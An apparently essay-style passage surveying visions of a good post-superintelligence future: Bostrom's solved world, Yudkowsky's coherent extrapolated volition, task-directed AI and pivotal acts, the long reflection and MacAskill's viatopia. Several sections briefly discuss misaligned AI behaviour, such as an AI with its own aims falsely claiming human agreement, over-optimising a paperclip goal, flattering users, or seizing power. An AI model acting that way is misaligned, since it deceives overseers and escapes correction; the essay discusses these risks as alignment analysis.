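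Some people would find pleasure alone empty, so Bostrom adds what he calls experience texture, which means taking pleasure in something, such as beauty or an important truth. The runner might go through the woods at sunrise and see far more in them than anyone can now. With a better mind, she might also take an intense interest in how trees work.

She could also run because she values running itself. The robots can give her strong legs, but they can't do her running for her. Bostrom thinks many activities have this kind of value, including games, art and time with friends.

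If the runner wants something to aim at, she can give herself an artificial purpose. Bostrom's example is golf. Nobody needs a ball to be in a hole, and placing it there by hand would be easier than using a club, but the rules are part of the goal, so carrying the ball doesn't count. The runner could likewise decide to finish ten kilometres in under an hour on unmodified legs, and a machine that carried her to the finish would not help her do that. Such shortcuts already exist. Alexander says a helicopter could take climbers up Everest, but everyone knows that would be cheating.

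Social and cultural ties can give her purposes that she didn't simply invent. Suppose her brother wants her to run with him, and she cares about what he wants. Only she can give him that, so she has a real reason to go. Bostrom admits that the bare version of this sounds "a bit hokey", but thinks traditions and shared commitments create many similar reasons. A family that runs every year in memory of a grandmother would not be keeping the tradition if it sent robots. Greenberg gives the example of a wedding speech, which may disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, even if the speech is good.

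Bostrom also thinks that subtler values would become more important once the urgent ones had been dealt with, much as stars become visible after sunset. People now have to prevent pain and fight injustice, so honouring ancestors or giving a life a beautiful shape seems minor. In a solved world there might be time to take such things seriously. He can't show that these values would be enough, but the idea helps explain why we might be bad at judging a life without emergencies.

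Bostrom is less worried about boredom than Yudkowsky, whose Fun Theory requires ever-growing challenges. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom concedes that Shakespeare might stop being interesting after a few decades of study, but says that your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century before. If so, much of the value of a long life could come from things people are happy to repeat.

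### Would it be enough?

Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift in a year, and competitions would reward whoever missed the fewest training sessions. If athletes had robot bodies, the one who could pay for the best body would win. Rules might restrict both, but it would be hard to say what counted as an unfair advantage when every advantage was known in advance or bought.

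This is a good objection to contests that are interesting because of who wins, but it is weaker against the runner's private goal. Most people who enter a marathon know they won't win and have a fair idea of their finishing time, but they still want to run it.

He also finds some of the social purposes gimmicky. One person could pledge to be miserable unless another climbed Everest, which would give the climber a way to help, but the misery would exist only to provide the purpose. The brother who likes company is a better example, because he doesn't want it just to give his sister a purpose. How much purpose a solved world would contain probably depends on how many wants of this kind people kept.

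Alexander likes Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where the technology doesn't work. Someone who fell into a crevasse there would be in real danger, because nothing would rescue them. But they might change their mind as they lay injured and beg for help. People would have to decide in advance whether to allow places where no one can opt out of the danger, and Alexander points out that such decisions would give them politics to argue about. His largest complaint is that he isn't sure he could write a story about happy and meaningful lives in deep utopia. According to *New Book Summary*, Bostrom thinks people should want good lives, even if they make undramatic stories. That is a fair answer, since many happy years would make dull novels. But a story also has to fit the parts of a life together, and Bostrom does little of that.

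Plasticity, the power to alter one's own mind, solves the problem of purpose only for people who hold certain views about wellbeing. If the runner misses having a real purpose, she could remove the wish for one. A hedonist should have no objection if she ends up happier. On a desire theory, she would then have everything she wanted, but critics could say that she had done to herself what the monastery did to the orphan who could imagine no other life. Someone whose objective list includes achievement would say that she was still missing it and no longer noticed.

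Hammerton examines Bostrom's account of meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has a theory that a meaningful life is directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. If machines can produce everything better, people in a solved world can't meet that condition. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be virtuous and to love and appreciate what is good, which people in utopia could do better than we can. Bostrom's own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", allows a life to be meaningful without producing anything good.

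Hammerton thinks the theory deserves consideration but isn't groundbreaking, and that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. As a fallback, Bostrom suggests that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning. Hammerton points out that Bostrom gives no idea of how much meaning is worth compared with pleasure, which we need in order to judge whether they would. Bostrom's optimism is therefore more of a considered hunch than a conclusion. He has shown that a solved world could contain many good things, but not that together they would satisfy someone who thinks being needed matters a great deal.

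### Does a thought experiment need a route?

Bostrom told Greenberg that before reaching anything like a solved world, people would have to deal with alignment, governance and the treatment of digital minds, meaning computer minds that may deserve moral concern. The book "just brackets all of that" so that he can ask what comes afterwards. He thinks somebody should ask that question at some point, but that people should spend most of their time making sure they get there.

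Assuming a solved world is reasonable if the aim is to find out what we value, just as nobody rejects Nozick's experience machine because he couldn't build one. In a passage printed in Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia*, Bostrom compares deep utopia to a particle accelerator, which creates extreme conditions to show what things consist of. Similarly, removing the health benefits of running lets the runner find out whether she cared about anything else in it.

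But assuming that people govern well and use superintelligence well is different from assuming that a machine works. People who had used superintelligence well would presumably have settled many of the questions the book asks, such as whether to choose bliss or difficult games. Bostrom could mean something weaker, perhaps just that there is no war, poverty or disease. Then people would still have to decide who may alter whose mind, and the world would not be fully solved. Smith complains in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* that even in utopia some people will be "more equal than others", which would matter a great deal if those people controlled the technology that alters minds.

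The missing route matters more for Bostrom's other aim. He hopes people in an AI company, a government or a worldwide deliberation will read the book before deciding what future they want. They would have to choose among futures they could reach, and would need to know which choices they could later undo. The book may put them in a generous and open-minded mood, which he thinks would help. But when Greenberg asked how to improve global coordination today, Bostrom said it was hard to find anything that would make much difference. He thought that if the world does become coordinated at the highest level, it will most likely be through the arrival of advanced AI, either because one actor becomes powerful enough to impose itself on everyone or because new technology makes it easier to agree. A person who objects to one of these routes might gladly accept the other.

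Bostrom writes that people should ask about the "optimal trajectory" instead of the optimal state. Cuthbertson presents this as Bostrom's answer to what makes life meaningful, so it concerns how lives should develop, not how to solve alignment or governance. Bostrom's advice about leisure is more useful on the way there, because people may lose their jobs long before anyone can edit a brain, and schools could start preparing them for leisure now. But a leisure culture would be little comfort to people with no income, and whether they have an income depends on the government, which Bostrom assumes is good.

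### Would the people there be like us?

The economist Robin Hanson finds it hard to care about Bostrom's question, because a solved world would contain creatures far more capable than us, and he is more interested in what they would do than in how someone like him would pass the time. He also thinks it quite unlikely that people like us would stay rich, peaceful and in full control for long. Another reviewer complains that Bostrom raises the danger that population growth will make everyone poor again but says too little about how to avoid it. Bostrom can accept these doubts about whether a solved world could come about and last in the face of competition, and still ask what life there would be like.

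Hanson's doubt about values is more damaging. He thinks Bostrom is really asking how left-wing academics in rich Western countries could be happy in a solved world. People from other cultures and centuries might care more about honour, conquering their enemies or having as many descendants as there are stars, and Bostrom says little about these. Hanson compares him to people in the Soviet Union who, according to one story, hoped to find aliens because they assumed such clever beings would be communists. Values have changed a great deal in a few centuries, so Hanson sees no reason to expect today's to last for a billion years.

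Bostrom seems aware of the problem. He told Greenberg that people who grow up with AI companions may come to see a preference for human company as a hang-up of their elders, and that he finds it hard to say who would be right. He could also reply that present-day people will make the early decisions and can only start from their own values. But then the book is mainly useful for deciding which changes to allow, and a poor guide to how the eventual inhabitants would want to live. Davis thinks any humans who lived to see a plastic utopia would change, and would want to, and that most of its inhabitants would be other kinds of beings. *Letter from Utopia* compares the change to a baby growing into an adult in small steps. Each step might be easy to accept, but together they could still lead to lives that nobody today would have chosen.

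## Letting an AI work out what people would want

Writing down today's values for a powerful AI to follow may make a mistake permanent. If human values are as complex as Yudkowsky thinks, the list will also be incomplete. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a hypothetical designer who gives an AI ten moral principles and leaves no way to correct them.

Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build a superintelligence and wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be as useless as their telling him to follow the Qur'an. But each side might accept the advice to find out what everyone would want if they knew more and thought better.

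Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea on an alignment reference site, compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI or accept a figure halfway between, but they could still agree that the AI should work out the mass from the evidence. The comparison assumes there is an answer to find, which is much clearer for the electron's mass than for values.

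### Whose wishes, and how the AI would idealise them

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would respect his decision but not his volition, which is to have box B.

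The AI would start from everyone alive at the time. It would model each person's mind in as much detail as needed and estimate how their wishes would change under four idealisations. One corrects their factual beliefs, as in Fred's case. Another gives them more time and ability to think. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after thinking for another week.

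The AI would also work out what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he were less hateful. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. In the last idealisation, people go on growing up together, so the AI has to estimate how they would influence one another.

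The results would often be uncertain, and Yudkowsky describes this with three quantities. Spread is how unpredictable the idealised person's wishes are. Muddle is how far they contradict one another, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, ranging from results they would readily agree with to ones that would baffle them.

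### What counts as agreement

The AI would act where many people's idealised wishes agree strongly and few people strongly object. Yudkowsky says a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when the wishes are those of our distant future selves. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

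Where people's wishes conflict, or the AI can't predict them, it should leave the options open. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would want protection from an AI that turns people into paperclips, but people would disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should provide the protection and let people choose their own toppings. If it found no agreement about anything, it should shut down safely.

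Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure people would want instead. They might choose a constitution, or no AI at all. Within days of drafting the paper, he began to doubt his own rules about agreement, because if changing the rules required near-unanimity, people could be stuck with the programmers' first attempt.

### Three people who disagree

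Suppose humanity consists of three people, and the AI has idealised their wishes perfectly. They have to decide whether to leave a distant galaxy untouched (A), settle it with humans (B) or fill it with new kinds of minds (C). Ann loves wilderness and ranks A over B over C. Ben wants someone to use the galaxy, preferably humans, so he ranks B over C over A. Cara would welcome new minds but thinks there are enough humans already, so she ranks C over A over B.

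Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. So whichever option the AI picks, two of the three would prefer another. It wouldn't help if they knew more, because these rankings are already idealised.

The AI could stay silent, but that would favour whoever prefers what happens by default. Here the galaxy would remain untouched, which is Ann's first choice, although Ben and Cara would both rather fill it with new minds.

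The AI could instead hold the vote in rounds. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C faces A first, C wins and then loses to B. Whoever sets the order therefore chooses the outcome. Awarding two points for a first place and one for a second doesn't help either, since every option gets three points.

Counting the strength of preferences, as CEV does, could break the tie. Suppose each person scores their favourite at 10 and their least favourite at 0, while Ann scores B at 9, Ben scores C at 4 and Cara scores A at 3. B wins with 19 points to C's 14 and A's 13. But this assumes that Cara's 10 reflects as strong a preference as Ann's. If Cara cares twice as much and the AI doubles her scores, C wins with 24 points to B's 19. Someone has to make a value judgement about how to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

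A lottery would avoid the comparison, but it can go badly wrong in a larger population. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with pointing out the danger of using a lottery as the starting point for bargaining. Suppose everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator unless they all agree on a deal. If 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, the other 99% face a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100. That averages −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire future in exchange for not creating hell.

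Yudkowsky could reply that people can replace whatever rule the AI starts with. But they would need a rule for choosing the replacement, and their rankings of the possible replacements might form a cycle too. The AI would not always need such a rule. If a fourth option were to kill all three people, and each of them ranked it last, the AI could rule it out. CEV is therefore more convincing as a way to prevent disasters than as a way to choose the best future. Yudkowsky himself guesses that people would want it to provide "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to them.

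### Asking for what is right

Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. Pablo's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. It is one of four ways to give an AI acceptable motives in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as listed in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014). The other three are to write the values in directly, as with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, to give the AI only modest aims, and to start with a mind that already has good motives and make it more intelligent. Bostrom favours indirect methods for settling ultimate aims because "we may not know what we truly want" (quoted in a blog's chapter summary, *Superintelligence*, 2020).

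One of Bostrom's alternatives to CEV, which he calls moral rightness, would avoid having to combine people's wishes (discussed in Haggstrom 2014). The AI would work out what is morally right, where it might succeed though humans have failed, and then do it. If there were a fact about which use of the galaxy was best, the cycle between Ann, Ben and Cara would no longer matter.

But there may be no such fact, or people might hate the answer. If pleasure is the only good and the total view is correct, it might be right to replace humans with whatever feels the most pleasure for its size. Bostrom therefore considers a milder version, in which the AI rules out anything morally impermissible and uses humanity's CEV to choose among the remaining options. If all three uses of the galaxy were permissible, the cycle would return.

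Yudkowsky thinks CEV already covers the possibility of moral truth, because idealised people would accept any argument good enough to persuade every open-minded person. This won't satisfy someone who thinks moral truths could exist without ever persuading humans.

### Who decides how to idealise people?

Different ways of idealising the same person may give different answers. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and says several years of education could turn him into any of several people, who would design different AIs. CEV would leave options open where these versions of Fred disagree. But programmers might also define idealisation in several reasonable ways, each of which would be endorsed on reflection by the people idealised that way. Yudkowsky says he would accept any of these definitions as long as it led to a nice place to live.

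That is surprisingly relaxed for someone who thinks a small mistake about values can ruin nearly everything. It makes sense only if every reasonable definition keeps the values that matter most. He does say programmers should get no more than about three tries at finding an answer they like. Choosing among three options gives them only about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future.

The philosopher David Sobel has raised a stranger problem, which a reader brings up in a comment on Arbital's page. A perfect version of someone might think the real person's life so limited that the real person would be better off dead. The reader suggests giving the idealised version only knowledge and skills that the real person could eventually acquire, so that it would see the real person as misinformed rather than hopeless. But this is another decision about how to idealise people that someone has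 to make before the AI starts.

### Who counts, and what if most people are selfish?

Arbital's account includes everyone alive but leaves out animals. If people would care about animals on reflection, people's idealised wishes would protect animals anyway, whereas including animals' own wishes might be a mistake that nobody could undo. Arbital acknowledges that programmers could use the same argument to include only themselves. Its reply is partly political, since living people, unlike animals, can oppose the project if it ignores them. Babies can't oppose it either, but are included because ignoring them would be unkind and might offend their relatives.

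A commenter replies that other people would disagree about whose wishes should count and by how much. Someone rich might want wishes weighted by influence, and someone with many children might want future generations to count. Equal weights may also be a poor way to avoid a fight, because they take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, who are the people best placed to obstruct the project.

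Another risk of including everyone is that most people, say 90%, might allow the creation of conscious beings for their owners to hurt, even after idealisation. In 2004 Yudkowsky declined to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three of any ten rights wrong. He was willing to consider a "Last Judge", a person who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. But according to one of his laws of fun, even a good future would shock the judge at first.

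Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would also work out the idealised wishes of the project's contributors, who could approve or reject the result for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would recalculate after removing any part of people's idealised wishes that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. If they rejected that too, the AI would shut down. This might prevent something terrible, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

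### Could the AI impose values of its own?

An AI with aims of its own could claim that humanity agreed with it. Norman points out in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* that we have no straightforward way to check whether an AI's extrapolation matches what we would really endorse. Yudkowsky would have the AI stop when it was too uncertain, and would not trust it until it was better than its programmers at checking its own work. These precautions help against honest mistakes, but they depend on the AI being aligned well enough to report its doubts. Yudkowsky considers building such an AI harder than deciding what it should do.

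Modelling billions of people could also cause harm, because models that were detailed enough might be conscious. Yudkowsky would require models that aren't conscious, but he worries that this requirement could bias the results.

Norman also describes a decentralised version, in which each person has an AI that works out their wishes and bargains with other people's AIs, so no single system would represent humanity. But an AI that represents someone's wishes could gradually shape those wishes, and nothing would catch a moral error that everyone shared. Yudkowsky opposes starting with separate individuals because people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one if they wanted to, but might not be able to move back.

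### A limited AI first

By the time of the Arbital page, CEV was meant for a second AI at the earliest. An AI pursuing CEV would act on its own with no fixed end, guided by hard-to-define ideas such as "knowing more". Getting all this right on the first attempt seemed unlikely, so the first AI was meant to do something much smaller.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. Bostrom calls this kind of AI a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. Specifying an order to cure cancer without killing the patients would still be hard, but probably easier than specifying everything people value. The AI could ask its users questions as it worked, and its designers could make it only as capable as the task required. The page says this might reduce the problem from "impossibly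 difficult" to "insanely difficult".

Bostrom also thought modest aims would be easier to give an AI than a full set of values. This surprised a reader in the discussion *Superintelligence 14 motivation selection methods*, because Bostrom had shown that even an AI told to make exactly ten paperclips might fill the universe with computers to become more certain that it had made ten. A safe task therefore needs limits on effort and side effects as well as on the result.

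The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that genies were the best way to do this. In the discussion under Arbital's page, he argued that asking humans about every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical and leave the AI at a great disadvantage. He preferred an AI that usually predicted what instructions people would give and only occasionally asked them. Such an AI wouldn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that people wouldn't order their own deaths. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to get an AI to make a burrito with few side effects than to predict people's views on whether making it was right. He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign would be much harder to build. The disagreement matters for how to reach a good future, because a careful project may lose to a careless one if it is too slow.

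Using a limited AI gives people a first step, which Fun Theory and the solved world do not. The AI would carry out a pivotal act, one that removes the immediate danger, for example by preventing anyone from building an unsafe superintelligence. People could then take their time deciding on ultimate aims, perhaps through the long reflection that other writers propose, and might choose CEV for a later AI. Rival groups could agree to this sequence without agreeing on what a good future contains.

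But the first task can't be neutral. If the AI is to stop unsafe projects, somebody has to decide which projects are unsafe and how long the ban should last. Arbital acknowledges that users would be tempted to misuse the AI for as long as they had it, whereas people would be tempted to misuse a sovereign mainly while they were building it.

Being correctable doesn't solve this, because a correctable AI obeys whoever has the authority to correct it. The plan doesn't specify who should have that authority, or what would make them give up their power once the danger had passed. The groups involved could agree on checks and balances beforehand, as Arbital suggests for CEV. But after a successful pivotal act, the people controlling the AI might be too powerful for anyone to hold them to the agreement.

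Yudkowsky has since become more pessimistic, and now thinks the first step is to stop trying to build superintelligence. In his 2023 note on Arbital, he wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for humans of ordinary intelligence, even if they had a long time to deliberate. By 2025 he and Soares were arguing in a book that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. In a review that shares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains that engineers who lose a spacecraft can pay for another attempt, while the book argues that a failure to control superintelligence could kill everyone. That applies to a limited superintelligence too, since its users could find out whether they were able to correct it only by running it.

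Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) remains the leading example of asking an AI to work out people's ultimate aims. In 2026, Norman suggested that people might first reflect for a long time themselves, then use what they learned to set CEV's starting rules.

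## Aiming for a good intermediate state

The long reflection, which Norman would place before CEV, comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. They think people can know what would put humanity in a good position to choose its future without knowing which future it should choose. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then take its time working out what to aim for, and only then act on its largest plans.

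### Getting to safety

Ord calls the first stage existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. A low risk isn't enough by itself, because it adds up over time. *What is existential security?*, a forum post about Ord's idea, quotes his example of a steady risk of 1% per century. Humanity would then last another 100 centuries on average, which is only 5% of the time it has already survived. But if the risk fell by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be

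0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 90%

Ord thinks a continuing fall in risk may be easier to achieve than it looks, because a good institution for managing risk keeps working in later centuries and the number of dangerous technologies left to invent may be limited. But nobody can measure the risk this precisely, so people might disagree for a long time about whether they were safe enough to move on.

Existing institutions mostly learn from their mistakes, which doesn't work for mistakes that nobody survives. Ord wants institutions that find out about new dangers early and are able and willing to act decisively, sometimes with nearly every country moving at once. This could mean reforming the UN Security Council or creating new bodies. He doesn't want a single world government, because it could become a permanent tyranny. He prefers the fewest binding international rules that could stop one or two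 countries from endangering everyone.

### Ten thousand years of thinking

MacAskill wants a long reflection because, like Norman, he thinks today's confident moral beliefs may be badly wrong. Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, but he defended slavery. In 2018 interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before anyone settled other stars. He compared those 10,000 years to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career, since humanity might last for billions of years.

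In the meantime, people would avoid commitments they couldn't undo and improve things that help on almost any moral view, such as intelligence, empathy and cooperation. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it, an instruction close to Bostrom's moral rightness proposal. He would have AIs produce moral arguments while people made the judgements, and perhaps very gradually let AIs make more of the decisions.

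A debate among billions of people might look more like politics than philosophy. When an interviewer raised this, Ord agreed that present political debate falls far short of what a long reflection would need. He hopes for a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than one that reflects who is powerful today, though nobody taking part could check whether they had reached such a consensus.

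There may also be no single answer. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), points to Athens and Sparta, each organised around goods that the other had to give up. MacAskill had allowed for this, suggesting that people who couldn't resolve a disagreement might devote part of the universe to art and ordinary flourishing and another to pure bliss.

Another worry is that people who only think will make mistakes they would have noticed by trying things. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defence of the idea, would prefer people to reflect while expanding into space. *The Long (Self-)Correction* also stresses that people often learn from others that they are wrong. Small communities could test some ways of living with little danger, but nobody can test a permanent decision about the whole universe before making it.

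### Who would enforce the pause?

Hanson thinks a long reflection would require much more power than Ord's minimal rules. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Millions of people make similar small choices, and within a few decades the combined result is enormously expensive to undo. The spread of cities built around cars might be an example. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far closer control of people's lives than preventing nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would need a real world government. People might also get used to a world with little change and come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever.

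In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant replied that a pause need only forbid changes that people couldn't reverse even in principle. Another answered that changes are only ever more or less difficult to reverse, so strictly speaking nothing except extinction is irreversible. That is a fair point about the word, but governments could instead ban a short list of specific actions. *How to make the future better*, an essay in Forethought's series, suggests delaying the widespread settlement of space. Almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and how they are first divided could shape the future for a very long time. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and a ban on settling other stars is much closer to that than to a freeze on everything.

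Somebody would still have to enforce the ban. Even within the solar system, a company or country might capture a billion times the energy that reaches Earth from the sun, and could then outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Stocker argues that this kind of temptation would cause a pause to collapse. The more people expect somebody to break it, the less they gain by waiting, and the more reason they have to break it first. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could maintain it. That seems too strong for a ban on settling space, since inspectors could watch rocket launches without controlling most people's lives, though a ban on dangerous AI might need much closer surveillance.

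Stocker also thinks people would have to make some of the most important decisions before the reflection began. To remove the danger of nuclear war, they might need a world government or a single country with all the nuclear weapons. To think well enough about ethics, they might alter their own brains. Both are decisions the reflection was supposed to examine. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* raises the possibility that safety and keeping options open trade off so constantly that treating them as separate stages makes no sense. This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer safety measures that people could later undo, even when irreversible ones would work slightly better.

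Some defenders of the pause say the alternatives are worse. One participant in the forum discussion would rather risk an endless reflection than have AI destroy humanity or economic pressure gradually strip away human values. Another pointed out that Ord's reflection would start only after people had dealt with most such dangers, so it couldn't protect people from those dangers.

AI might make the pause much shorter. Stocker considers an estimate that all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10^36 operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform a million times as many, 10^42, every second. *For A Deep Reflection* makes the more modest claim that AI might achieve more in a few years than people alone could in 1,000. A pause of a few years would be easier to enforce, and hundreds of generations wouldn't have to wait for their descendants' benefit. But people would have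 to build the AI first, and Stocker warns that they might make the irreversible mistakes while doing so.

The philosopher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, has a different objection to concentrating on survival now and leaving wiser descendants to decide whether the future should be large or small. He argues that this works only if thoughtful people who are willing to change their minds end up in control, in which case they will already have avoided most bad futures. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where things go wrong unexpectedly and compassionate people lose control, and leaving ethics until later does nothing to prevent those cases.

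### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as an intermediate state in which society is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will contain. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who has little idea what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. A viatopia needn't last long if superintelligence speeds up the thinking about what future to aim for.

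MacAskill contrasts this with designing an ideal society, which people have done confidently since Plato, usually with results that later generations found repellent. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one by one, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopianism. He likes much about that approach, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once and thinks people will need a larger aim to decide which matter most.

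Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the essay, defines viatopia more precisely. It assigns a value of 100 to an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from today, and counts a society as a viatopia if the expected value of its future is at least 50. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing would qualify, since its expected value is 0.6 × 90 = 54, while a society certain to have a pleasant future worth 45 would not.

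This definition includes some alarming cases, such as a society with a 55% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 45% chance of extinction. That society scores 55, but few people would call it a good place to stop. MacAskill suggests another definition for people who don't think value can be measured on such a scale. It requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, which excludes the 55/45 society and fits the comparison with education better.

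The present might already meet the numerical definition. Someone who gives humanity a 90% chance of survival, and expects it to achieve on average 80% of what is possible if it survives, would give the present a score of 72. With the 20% average assumed earlier, the score would be 18. So whether humanity needs to reach a viatopia or only to preserve one depends on how hard a near-best future is to achieve.

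MacAskill describes what such a society would have by adapting John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Societal primary goods are things that would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. MacAskill's examples are material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

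A society with cruel aims would find these useful too. MacAskill adds conditions that should help a society steer towards good aims. A wide variety of futures should remain possible, and people should have the ability and motivation to reflect on their values. Public deliberation should let better arguments win over time, and decisions should help people get what they value. The arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. He calls the list provisional and doesn't give an order for meeting the conditions. That order could matter a great deal, because a society that became enormously powerful before it learned to deliberate well might commit itself to something terrible.

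### Should AI go faster or slower?

MacAskill asks whether people should speed up AI to cure disease and create abundance, or slow down and invest in wisdom, security and coordination. He uses the question to show the limits of solving problems one by one, but doesn't work through it with his own list. Suppose a government could let AI development run at full speed or hold it back for five years.

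| Part of viatopia | Reason to speed up | Reason to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance and technology | Cures and wealth arrive sooner | |
| Avoiding war | AI might help countries negotiate and check agreements | Countries have longer to agree before one gains a decisive lead |
| Gains from trade | There is more to trade | A country with a sudden lead might take things instead of trading for them |
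| Low risk of catastrophe | AI might improve defences against pandemics | Researchers have longer to make AI safe |
| Open options | | People make fewer commitments in a hurry |
| Reflection and deliberation | AI might supply better arguments | People have longer to understand the changes |
| Decisions that reflect what people value | More people who are ill now live to take part | Governments have longer to consult people |
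| Stability | | Institutions have longer to adapt |

MacAskill doesn't say how much each part is worth, so counting the entries wouldn't settle the matter. His definition is more helpful because it concerns the value of the whole future. If humanity could last a billion years and each year were equally valuable, a five-year delay would reduce the total value by about one part in 200 million. Reducing the risk of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point would be worth 20,000 times as much as avoiding that delay.

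The definition therefore favours slowing down if that makes catastrophe even slightly less likely. But a less careful rival might keep going and take the lead, in which case the delay could make catastrophe more likely. The government would have to estimate which effect is larger, and the idea of viatopia doesn't help with that.

Many people would also die of curable diseases during the five years. Those deaths count for very little in a sum that covers a billion years, but someone who thinks governments have special duties to people alive now could accept all the estimates and still choose to speed up.

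Viatopia and the problem-by-problem approach would both pursue most of the societal primary goods, so a reader asked MacAskill for examples of actions on which they would disagree. The ban on settling other stars is a plausible example. Nobody is suffering from space settlement today, so it wouldn't appear on a list of urgent problems, but settling other stars could close off more futures than almost anything else people might do.

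### Keeping options open without losing them

Like Norman's process visions, viatopia needs some rules that are hard to change. MacAskill asks for both open options and stability, but doesn't say how much of one to give up for the other.

Keeping options open for humanity also means taking some away from particular people. If a group wants to settle a distant star, letting them do so may end everyone else's chance to leave the star untouched, but stopping them takes away their chance to go. Ann, from the earlier galaxy example, would want to stop the group, while Ben would want to let them leave, and each could claim to be protecting an option.

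Education keeps a teenager's options open for a while, but eventually she has to choose some and give up others. A reader of the newsletter suggested that humanity should never make that kind of choice, and should always be on its way to something better. MacAskill's definition allows for this because he counts a society's whole history as the outcome, so a near-best future could be one in which people never stop revising their aims. But such a society could never promise a minority permanent rights, and some minorities would want that promise.

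The same reader asked whether a safe superintelligence would be better than humans at answering these questions. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill said he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI, so its character will affect how well they reflect. An AI that flatters its users could strengthen the views they already hold. He would like AI to help people examine their values without telling them that a particular moral theory is true.

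He also suggested that AI might be safer with a broad goal than with none, since an AI without a goal could pick up a random one in training. His example of a broad goal, which is close to viatopia, was a world in which power is widely distributed, AIs are not in charge and people can reflect. MacAskill takes seriously a good argument against this, that an AI with no aims of its own has no reason to seize power. He thinks only evidence can settle the question. For now, a few people at a few companies decide what character AI has, and the rest of society has little say.

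### Could markets do the job?

Another reader thought competitive markets might already be the best route to viatopia. Governments would prevent any one superintelligence from dominating and would tax pollution and other activities that harm third parties. People could then pursue what they wanted, and a good future would emerge without anyone designing it.

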